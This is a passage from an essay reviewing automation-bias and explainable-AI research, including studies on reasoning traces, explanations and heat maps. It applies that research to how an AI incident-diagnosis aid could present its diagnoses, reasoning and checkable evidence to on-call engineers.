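An aid with too little evidence for a diagnosis can guess, or it can report only the system state and leave the engineer to investigate. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) tested something close to this choice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control task with an aid that was right several times in a row. Then, without warning, the aid disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another.

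Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy much more than missing advice did. People whose aid had disappeared took longer and became somewhat less accurate. The researchers concluded that an aid should show when it is less confident, but their result also supports withholding a weak diagnosis.

Few language models seem to report only the system state unless prompted to. The models Tran and colleagues tested had only a brief summary of each incident, yet they nearly always named a cause, and it was usually wrong. Engineers would have lost some time with a state report, but it would not have led them to investigate the wrong fault.

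A team can make this choice separately for each type of fault. In the earlier example, engineers lost time on average by following the aid's hardware diagnoses, so for hardware faults it could report:

> Two of eight servers stopped responding at 14:10. No diagnosis: hardware logs unavailable.

### Why the studies disagree

Sarter and Schroeder, Rovira and colleagues, and the helicopter study all found that people did worst when the aid told them what to do. Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference between aids that did and did not recommend actions. The groups were small, so chance may explain the conflict, but the tasks also differed in how much an instruction could add.

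An instruction is likely to matter more when the diagnosis leaves several actions open. In the life-support simulation, a student who accepted the diagnosis of a blocked valve would order its repair. The list of actions helped her keep the system stable in the meantime, but she had already made the mistake by accepting the diagnosis. The helicopter pilots, by contrast, had several routes to choose from, and the suggestion drew them towards one. For a faulty deployment, rolling back is so obvious that "Roll it back" may add little to the diagnosis. For a failing database, the engineer might restart it, add memory or switch to a backup, and an instruction could stop her from comparing these options.

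A meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation went with better routine performance and a lower workload, but also with worse performance when the automation failed and poorer awareness of what the system was doing. The harm appeared most likely where an aid went from analysing information to selecting an action, which is also the step from a diagnosis to an instruction. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA is the degree of automation, and the "lumberjack effect" is named for the idea that taller trees fall harder.

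But the meta-analysis is weaker evidence about overreliance than it seems, because its main measure of performance after a failure was how well people did the task by hand once the aid had stopped. That is closer to the case in the process-control experiment where the aid was missing than to the case where it was wrong. An engineer who can diagnose an outage alone could still accept a wrong diagnosis if given one.

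The experiments in the meta-analysis also lacked real operators in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to fill that gap in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), a study of expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The operators used a manual version and three more automated versions of a computerised system that helped them through test procedures. With more automation, they performed no worse during faults, and their awareness of the situation improved on the researchers' measure.

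Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested a different kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the support system kept working. One would expect a working aid to help people deal with a broken valve, and it may help more when it does more for them. They also point out that eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them less involved.

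The nuclear study is a reason not to assume that professionals will behave like students. It doesn't show how they respond to a wrong instruction, because they never received one. The pilots in the icing and helicopter experiments did receive wrong advice, and their training did not prevent the harm. The aids in all these studies were older or purpose-built systems with short, fixed messages. A language model can add a fluent justification to any instruction, which could make a wrong one more persuasive.

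### Deciding whether to include an instruction

An instruction saves the engineer the time she would need to work out the remedy, but it may lead her to act on more wrong diagnoses. Let s be the minutes it saves when the diagnosis is right, and let Δ be the increase in the share of wrong diagnoses she acts on. As before, p is the probability that the diagnosis is wrong and C the minutes she loses by acting on a wrong one. If the instruction does not affect how she treats right diagnoses, it is worth including when

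(1 − p) × s > p × Δ × C.

Suppose the aid is wrong in 20% of cases and the instruction saves two minutes when the aid is right. The instruction then saves an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 minutes, before counting mistakes. If a wrong rollback adds 25 minutes, the instruction is worthwhile as long as it raises the share of wrong diagnoses the engineer acts on by less than 32 percentage points. If the action is a switch to a backup database and a mistake adds two hours, the limit is about seven points.

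In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, the group that also saw recommended actions accepted the wrong diagnosis at a rate seven percentage points higher than the group that saw only the diagnosis, a difference of one student. The true effect could be large, or it could be below zero, so a team cannot decide from published results whether to include instructions. It has more reason to include them when the actions are easy to reverse, and to leave them out when a mistake would have serious consequences or several remedies are possible.

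Leaving out the instruction does not mean leaving the engineer without help. Like the helicopter's constraint display, the report can describe what each action would involve. In the deployment case, it might read:

> Card payments have been failing since 14:10, but only on servers running the new version. The likely cause is the 14:02 deployment. A rollback takes 10 minutes, and the database has not changed.

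This message begins with the state, so the engineer reads what is happening before she reads a cause. It then gives the diagnosis and the facts she needs to choose an action. Pilots in the helicopter study did equally well with the plain map, so the study gives no reason to think that the information about actions would help her catch a wrong diagnosis. But with that information, she would not have to find out whether a rollback is possible.

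If the aid can also carry out the rollback, the way it asks for approval may affect how carefully the engineer checks. Students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment could confirm an action whenever they liked, and they did so quickly. In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, the most automated aid waited for a fixed period and then acted unless the person vetoed it. People who used that aid spent more time checking its diagnoses than people who had to carry out the actions themselves. Manzey and colleagues caution that the groups in that study worked under different time pressure, and confirming early would not have made the repair start sooner. A three-minute countdown before an automatic rollback might likewise give the engineer time to compare the old and new servers, but if she is busy with something else, the rollback will go ahead unchecked.

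## Deciding how much of the AI's reasoning to show

A report can also include the reasoning behind its diagnosis. Suppose that in the certificate case the engineer clicks "Why?" under the message blaming the 14:02 deployment. Depending on how the aid works, she might see any of these invented texts:

| Type of text | What she reads |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | "Payments failing since 14:10. Deployment at 14:02, close in time. Database? Response times normal. Could compare old and new servers, but the timing fits. Probably the deployment..." and so on for two pages |
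| Reasoning summary | "Payments began to fail eight minutes after a deployment. The database was responding normally, so the deployment is the likely cause." |
| After-the-fact explanation | "New versions often contain faults that appear only under real traffic. Failures within minutes of a release are typical." |

The model writes the trace before it answers, and a summary condenses the trace. For an after-the-fact explanation, a model is given the question and the answer and has to justify the answer, perhaps without seeing the trace. In this example, the after-the-fact explanation would fit almost any deployment, and only the trace shows that the aid considered comparing the servers but didn't do it.

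A team can't always choose among these texts. In May 2026, Palod and colleagues wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed users what seemed to be summaries of their models' traces. DeepSeek R1 gave access to the full trace. OpenAI's gpt-oss models displayed a commentary separate from the trace, which Palod and colleagues suspect may be an after-the-fact justification. A team that builds its aid on such a model may not know what kind of text it is showing its engineers.

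### Whether the displayed reasoning is what produced the answer

Even a complete trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite research in which models' traces did not always match what had influenced their answers. They also cite experiments in which models gave right answers with traces that were meaningless to a reader. They report that a correct trace is only loosely related to a correct answer.

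An AI aid might attribute an outage to a deployment because most outages in its training data followed deployments, but write two paragraphs about database response times as its explanation. The engineer could confirm every number in those paragraphs and learn nothing about whether the deployment caused the outage.

The trace can still be useful, because a fact in it is evidence whether or not the model used it. For example, if the trace mentions that payments are failing on the old servers, the deployment is less likely to be the cause. But the engineer shouldn't treat the trace as a record of what the aid checked. When the aid is an agent, the log of its queries is a better record, since it shows whether the agent requested the error rate on the old servers.

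### Five formats tested on exam questions

Palod and colleagues' experiment on exam questions also tested traces and summaries, alongside the bare answers, one-sided explanations and two-sided explanations described earlier. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The last column of the table gives sensitivity, calculated from the two acceptance rates as in the earlier comparison of report formats.

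| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing the AI's reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. They conclude that traces and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because both make people accept more answers, right or wrong. Their figures for the trace do not fit that description, since a text that only persuaded would have raised acceptance of wrong answers too.

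The one-sided explanation, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong diagnoses, fits better. But if engineers reacted the same way to 100 diagnoses, 20 of them wrong, they would accept about 11 more right diagnoses and less than one more wrong one with the explanation. That would be worthwhile in most outages, though it depends on how much harm a wrong repair would do.

All of these differences are uncertain. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a gap between two formats has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, and probably more, because each person contributed several judgments. The trace's gain on right answers is about as large as that margin, and the two-sided explanation's seven-point advantage on wrong answers is well within it. The experiment can't show that a two-sided explanation helps people catch more errors than a bare answer does, and it can't rule out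 that a trace leads people to accept more of them.

The best format may also depend on what the reader already knows. Participants who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80% of cases correctly with the bare answer and 64% with the trace. Those who thought they could solve the problem with more time were least accurate with the bare answer, at 47%, and most accurate with the two-sided explanation, at 64%. Some of these subgroups were probably very small. Still, an engineer facing an unfamiliar outage resembles the people who needed more time, whereas one who repaired the same fault last week may need no explanation.

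Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped them. They found the one-sided explanation helpful in 83% of cases and the trace in only 57%. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly, because most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. A confusing trace may therefore be a sign that the answer is wrong. With summaries, people were about equally accurate whether they found the text helpful (57%) or not (58%). Perhaps the model that wrote the summaries removed the confusion that would have alerted readers to an error.

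### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

People answering exam questions they cannot verify are in a very different position from engineers handling an outage. Radiologists reading a scan are closer, because they are experts and can compare the AI's diagnosis with the image. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each.

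| GPT-4's output | Average length | Accuracy of GPT-4's first choice | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |
| Ranked list | 209 words | 65% | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |

The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong.

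Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning made the right diagnosis 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw little or no explanation. They did better mainly because they followed more of the AI's right diagnoses and also received more of them. Spitzer and colleagues say the difference arose because the reasoning helped radiologists to find and correct the AI's errors, but the two groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often.

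Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. They found no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across the formats, but this left them with fewer cases. The reasoning probably helped somewhat, by reducing underreliance.

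When the AI showed step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists followed its correct diagnoses about as often with a wrong explanation (94%) as with a right one (91%). This is reassuring if the AI has named the right cause, but it also suggests that people do not read the reasoning critically. An engineer might accept a correct diagnosis of the payment service and then waste time on a wrong explanation of how the fault spread.

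The ranked list did worst, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that this is because five named options look like a complete set, so radiologists stopped thinking of others. Part of the difference may be because GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list and in only four or five with the other formats, so the groups were not judging the same errors. Even so, a report that lists a deployment, a database fault, a network fault and a traffic surge might make an engineer less likely to think of an expired certificate.

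### Choosing the length

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge ChatGPT's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions, such as whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. Each answer had an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. The researchers had planted errors in seven of the answers, and afterwards grouped all 15 by length as short, medium or long.

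| Length of the answer | Wrong answers detected (95% interval) | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 80% |

Friedman and colleagues see a possible "sweet spot" at medium length, but the intervals overlap. The seven wrong answers were also split among three lengths, so each length had only two or three if the split was even. One unusually obvious error among the medium answers could have produced the pattern. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers would have needed short, medium and long versions of the same answer.

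The range of lengths was also narrow. The answers were 42 to 150 words long, so the shortest was about twice as long as the twenty-word diagnosis suggested earlier, and all were much shorter than a typical trace. Even the short answers contained reasoning, so the experiment did not test reports that give only a verdict.

The planted errors were also unusual because the researchers reversed the conclusion but left the analysis intact, so the two contradicted each other. One participant wrote that the breakdown seemed fine "but then there is a switch at the end". A careful reader can catch such an error without knowing the subject. When an AI diagnosis wrongly identifies a deployment as the cause, its reasoning normally supports that conclusion, so the engineer finds no contradiction in the text.

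Brief AI reasoning seems to persuade people about as well as extensive reasoning. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people agreed with an AI 88.7% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. When the experimenters then gave them a relevant fact and told them that the AI lacked it, agreement fell to 77.3% without reasoning, but only to 81.3% with brief and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Even brief reasoning therefore made people slightly less likely to act on what only they knew. An engineer, for example, might know that a colleague had planned to renew the certificate that afternoon, which the aid could not find in any log.

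Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer explanations made people more confident, so extra length may sometimes persuade. It also always takes time to read, which limits how much reasoning is worth showing.

Suppose the aid is right 80% of the time, and the engineer spends 15 minutes searching elsewhere each time she rejects a correct diagnosis. If showing the reasoning raises her acceptance of correct diagnoses by 15 percentage points, as the trace did in Palod and colleagues' experiment, and has no other effect, it saves an average of 0.8 × 0.15 × 15 = 1.8 minutes per diagnosis. She can read about 430 words in that time, at roughly 240 words a minute. A two-page trace would take longer to read than it saved, whereas a 60-word summary takes 15 seconds and would save time overall even if its effect were much smaller. The 15-point gain was measured on exam questions and may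 not carry over to outages, so a team should use its own figures.

### Flaws that readers overlook

More of the AI's reasoning is worth reading only if the engineer can tell good reasoning from bad. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 online workers whether an AI's reasoning contained an error. Each worker saw an image, a description of a social situation, the AI's judgment of whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its reasoning. The researchers had left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest in one of three ways.

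| Alteration | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| A missing step or premise | 39% |
| An invented detail | 66% |
| A contradiction | 69% |

Since 16% of readers reported errors in sound reasoning, even the 39% detection rate for missing steps probably includes some lucky guesses. A reader can find a contradiction or an invented claim on the page, but to notice a missing step, she has to think of it herself.

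In the certificate case, the aid's reasoning was faulty because it never compared the old servers with the new ones, and most readers would probably miss that omission. A summary makes the problem worse because it leaves steps out by design, so the engineer can't tell whether the aid skipped a check or the summary left it out. A short line such as "Not checked: servers on the old version" solves both problems.

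People who missed an error also agreed with the AI's judgment almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning, averaging 4.1 and 4.2 respectively on a seven-point scale. Those who found the error averaged 3.3. Finding the error may have lowered their agreement, or people who already disagreed may have read more critically. Park and colleagues' data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, an engineer who suspects the deployment from the start would be the least likely to find fault with an argument that blames it.

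Confident wording such as "it is evident that" made people less likely to report an error (41%, compared with 47% for neutral wording and 50% for hedged wording). It did not change how much people said they trusted the AI. A team that makes the AI sound more confident could therefore make its errors harder to find without seeing any change in surveys of users' trust.

These were moral judgments, on which people disagree anyway. No group saw the judgment without the reasoning. Participants also knew to look for errors because the question asked about them. An engineer who reads the reasoning to find out what to do next might notice fewer errors.

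A team could have a second model look for flaws before the engineer sees the report, but models have the same weakness. Park and colleagues gave the altered reasoning to six models, which caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. When the researchers asked specifically about missing steps, detection rose to 90%, but the models also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

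### Why explanations persuade

Concern about persuasive explanations predates chatbots. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations, whether or not they were right. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Quality Without Usefulness* that the explanations did not improve the combined performance of the people and the AI. Those explanations came from older systems, and language models add fluent prose, which may persuade in several ways.

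Fluent text looks like a sign of quality. Palod and colleagues suspect that reasoning traces convince people because they resemble a human expert's working, and that after-the-fact explanations do so because developers train models to give satisfying responses. Lukassen and colleagues tested whether the content of such text matters. They took forecasts of a household's electricity use and attached either the explanation written for that forecast or one written for a different forecast. Confidence rose slightly, from 3.81 out of 5 to 3.95 with the matching explanation and 3.90 with the mismatched one, and neither significantly improved accuracy.

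The judges in that experiment were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the result is only weak evidence about people. It applies more directly to a team that uses one model to check another's diagnoses. When Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the input data, the judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and only 15% with one. The explanations described the corrupted data as if it made sense. An aid that receives faulty measurements could also write a plausible account of them, and the model checking it might then be less likely to flag the diagnosis as unreliable than if it had seen the diagnosis alone.

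Another possibility is that people who feel they understand an AI also think it more competent and hand it some of the responsibility. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether used cars cost more than $15,000, with recommendations from an AI that was wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the recommendation.

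People who found the AI more transparent tended to rate it as more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome. Both beliefs were associated with switching from right answers to the AI's wrong ones. Among people with similar views of its competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer of these switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people catch errors but also encourages them to defer to the AI, and that the second effect was stronger.

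Their experiment supports the first step of this account better than the rest. The researchers randomly chose who saw explanations but could not assign beliefs, so someone who already liked the AI might have rated it highly on everything. Seeing an explanation was only weakly linked to adopting wrong advice. The correlation was 0.105, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and a value that small could easily arise by chance among 200 people.

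Explanations also save effort, because reading a reason is easier than looking for one. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI's answers against a source document. Adding a language model's explanation made them accept more answers than they did with the document alone. They were also more likely to accept lists and summaries, which are hard to check, and the paper suggests that they were avoiding the work of checking. Doctors may do the same. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) described a 2024 study in which explanations that pointed to part of an X-ray led doctors to trust the AI's advice more quickly, whether or not it was right.

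An explanation that saves effort can help even if it doesn't reduce overreliance. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, but people finished sooner and were often more accurate. If the aid is usually right, an explanation that helps the engineer roll back a minute sooner can be worth an occasional extra mistake.

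*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit. Its 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income exceeded a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

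People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw only the prediction, but they were no more accurate. Marusich and colleagues then separated right predictions from wrong ones and found that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. The extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated language, did not significantly increase reliance, and people who read them took longest to decide. The explanations appeared word by word and the clock started only once they were complete, so they took more time than the results suggest.

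### Deciding whether a bare verdict is enough

A team that leaves out the AI's reasoning mostly risks having its engineers reject correct diagnoses. All four kinds of explanation in Palod and colleagues' experiment raised acceptance of correct answers, and radiologists followed correct diagnoses most often when they had step-by-step reasoning. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice when they saw it as a single recommendation, and 77.4% when the AI broke it down by type of data and explained it.

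They also followed 64.6% of the wrong advice instead of 56.2%. Because the AI was right in 75% of cases, the fuller version still raised the share of correct decisions, from about 62% to 67%. At those acceptance rates, it would raise that share for any AI that was right more than 47% of the time. But if accepting wrong advice did three times as much damage as rejecting right advice, the AI would have to be right more than 72% of the time for the fuller version to be worth showing.

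Whether a bare verdict leads people to accept fewer wrong diagnoses depends on what the report would otherwise contain. People accepted less wrong advice with a bare verdict than with explained advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* and, apparently, in Marusich and colleagues' experiment. They accepted about as much with a bare verdict as with a reasoning trace on exam questions or step-by-step reasoning in radiology.

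A short diagnosis without an explanation has done clearly worse than one with an explanation that readers can check against something in front of them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases without an explanation, but in only 17.8% when a heat map marked the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. If the marked area looks healthy, the radiologist can see at once that something is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports a similar result from an experiment with 85 healthcare practitioners. Written explanations of chest X-rays led to overreliance, and adding heat maps to the text reduced it.

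However, explanations that point to part of an image do not always protect people from wrong advice. In the study that RSNA described, doctors who received wrong advice were right 23.6% of the time when the explanation pointed to part of the X-ray, and 26.1% of the time when it was more general.

Showing only the AI's verdict is more attractive when there is a deadline. In most of these experiments, participants could spend as long as they liked on the explanations. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, a time limit removed the benefit of a written explanation. In Tatasciore and Loft's vehicle task, extra reasoning still helped people who were hurried, probably because it was specific to the choice they faced and they could use it at a glance.

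A team can therefore decide how much reasoning to show by looking at the mistakes its engineers make. If they reject many correct diagnoses, a summary of two or three sentences is worth testing, because reasoning seems to help most with that problem. If they accept too many wrong ones, more reasoning is unlikely to help and an argument for the diagnosis may do harm, so it is better to show facts that would look different if the diagnosis were wrong. If the AI is nearly always right and a mistaken action is easy to reverse, little is lost by showing only the diagnosis.

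In each case, the team should keep the full trace and the log of the agent's queries, linked from the report but not displayed in it. Few engineers will open them at 14:12, but the person who reviews the incident the next day will need them to find out whether the aid ever checked the old servers.

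## Supplying evidence the engineer can check in time

Whether the on-call engineer compares the old and new servers at 14:12 depends largely on how much work the comparison takes. She needs about three minutes if she has to find two dashboards and filter each by version, but only ten seconds if the report already gives the failure rate for each version. A diagnosis can take a lot of time and effort to check whether the report is short or long.

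### Why people skip checks

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is not an inevitable weakness of human thinking. They see it as the result of a choice, often an unconscious one, about where to spend effort. Applied to the engineer, their argument has four steps:

1. She can accept the diagnosis, investigate the fault herself, or check the diagnosis.
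2. She tends to choose whatever seems to offer the most for the effort. Accepting costs almost nothing but sometimes leads to a mistake.
3. An explanation makes her more likely to check only if it makes checking cheaper.
4. An explanation that takes as much work to check as the fault takes to diagnose will therefore not reduce overreliance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use this to explain why so many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In one, people answered questions about a text with an AI's help, and reading the AI's explanation critically took about as much effort as reading the text.

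The argument depends on how worthwhile engineers think checking is, and they may misjudge this. An engineer who believes the aid is never wrong has no reason to take even ten seconds to check it. The argument also assumes that a person who checks will notice the error, but many of the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments opened the right readings and missed what the readings meant.

### Testing the argument with mazes

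In Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, online participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference to it in small or medium ones. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but anyone can follow a coloured line and see whether it crosses a wall.

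Another group received the same route as a written list, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze one step at a time. In both medium and large mazes, this group accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who saw no explanation.

Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance, with participants accepting fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, by contrast, the threat of losing money made people spend longer on hotel reviews without making them more accurate. This is probably because extra effort doesn't help people work out who wrote a review, as it does with solving a maze.

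In a small follow-up, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. That result is weak evidence about real explanations, because software that could detect its mistakes and mark them could also avoid making them.

Mazes suit the argument unusually well because a route is hard to find but easy to check. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (Stanford HAI, 2023), Vasconcelos says that AI developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than the task takes to do. "Maybe we need to build some," Vasconcelos adds.

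### How far the argument extends

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that whether the explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning matters much less for a single decision.

They support this with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. Usually it only showed which features had influenced the AI. In the other five, people could use the explanation to check the answer, for example when it drew a route through a maze or quoted a passage that contained the answer to a trivia question. Those five were the only tasks in which explanations clearly helped people and the AI do better together than either did alone.

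The match is less impressive than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. They also point out that verification often works in only one direction. A route through a maze that reaches the exit proves that there is a way out, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, an engineer who finds a flaw in the aid's argument for blaming the deployment hasn't ruled the deployment out, and she still has to find the cause.

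A review of older automation supports the same conclusion. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) examined 40 studies and found that automation bias affects people even when they have a single task, although many researchers had believed it occurs only when people juggle several. In the single-task cases, the task was typically diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the automation was hard to verify. Diagnosing an outage fits this description well. But the 40 studies differed in many other ways, and few reported whether the errors significantly exceeded those of a control group.

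*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* gives reason for caution. It reports an experiment with software that warns clinicians about prescriptions, in which more complex tasks did not produce more automation bias. Task complexity is not the same as the effort needed to check the software's advice, so the result doesn't refute the argument. However, the paper also notes that attempts to reduce automation bias, including those focused on verification, had achieved little.

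### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested checkable evidence with people doing the kind of work they normally do, under a time limit. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, of which 28 had a defect such as a missing component. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image.

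An AI gave each board a quality score out of 100, and a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers saw only the score, while others also saw a heat map marking where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. All of them had a picture of a faultless board beside the image of the board being scored.

Workers with heat maps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers with the score alone. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

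The same paper reports an experiment in which 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either a score or a score and a heat map. Here the radiologists with heat maps overruled 50.8% of wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those with only a score. The table gives the share of predictions each group followed, with sensitivity calculated from the two rates.

| Group | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Sensitivity, d′ |
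|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 2.61 |
| Factory workers, score and heat map | 98.6% | 3.1% | 4.06 |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 0.79 |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 82.1% | 49.2% | 0.94 |

Heat maps made the factory workers much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but mostly made the radiologists more willing to agree with the AI. That still improved the radiologists' overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right.

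Part of the contrast could be due to chance. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, so one unusual image could shift either result. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for their finding that the radiologists overruled wrong predictions less often.

The most plausible explanation, though, is that the factory workers could see for themselves whether a board was defective. If a heat map marks one corner, a worker can compare it with the same corner of the faultless board and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's lungs without the lesion, and a faint shadow may stay ambiguous however long she looks.

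The heat maps also contained different information. Those in the factory gave evidence about the board itself by marking where it differed from a faultless one, while those on the X-rays marked the regions that had most influenced the AI. A radiologist who learns that the upper left lung influenced the AI still has to decide what is there.

The radiologists may also have been more cautious to begin with, since missing a lesion is worse than raising a false alarm. They found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, with or without heat maps, while the AI alone found 71.4%. A radiologist who suspects a lesion whenever she is in doubt will overrule the AI when it misses one, even without an explanation. If heat maps made radiologists more willing to believe the AI when it found nothing, the radiologists could have caught fewer of its misses.

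Expertise probably doesn't account for the difference, since comparing a marked spot with a reference picture takes little training. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers, heat maps improved accuracy, averaged over faultless and defective boards, by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 points for the factory workers.

During an outage, servers still running the old version can serve as the faultless board, as can the same servers an hour earlier. A graph of errors on the new servers is much less useful without one of these comparisons beside it.

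### Sources, explanations and raw passages

An aid can also make its answers easier to check by linking to its sources. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with nine of those.

Participants rarely asked for sources until the researchers showed them example requests. When participants checked the sources for a wrong ChatGPT answer, they reached the right answer in seven cases and kept the wrong one in four. But having sources tended to make participants more confident, except when links were broken or irrelevant, so a link may reassure an engineer who never opens it.

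The researchers then ran a controlled experiment in which each participant answered eight factual questions with the help of an AI that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links, both or neither. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links reduced reliance on wrong answers.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. In the first study, for example, a ChatGPT response contained the claims that Paris had hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo and that each had hosted twice. The researchers did not assign inconsistencies at random, so other features of those explanations may have contributed. Still, a team that uses a second model to remove inconsistencies from its AI aid's explanations could be removing a useful warning.

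*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared AI explanations with the source passages they were based on. The study gave 80 online workers hard-to-verify claims, half of them false. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a third saw a verdict and short explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages.

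| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Correct overall | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% | Not compared here |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73% | 2.5 minutes |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% | 1 minute |

People with explanations were as accurate overall as people with passages and took less than half the time. But they accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts and spent about as long on wrong verdicts as on right ones. Some said the explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

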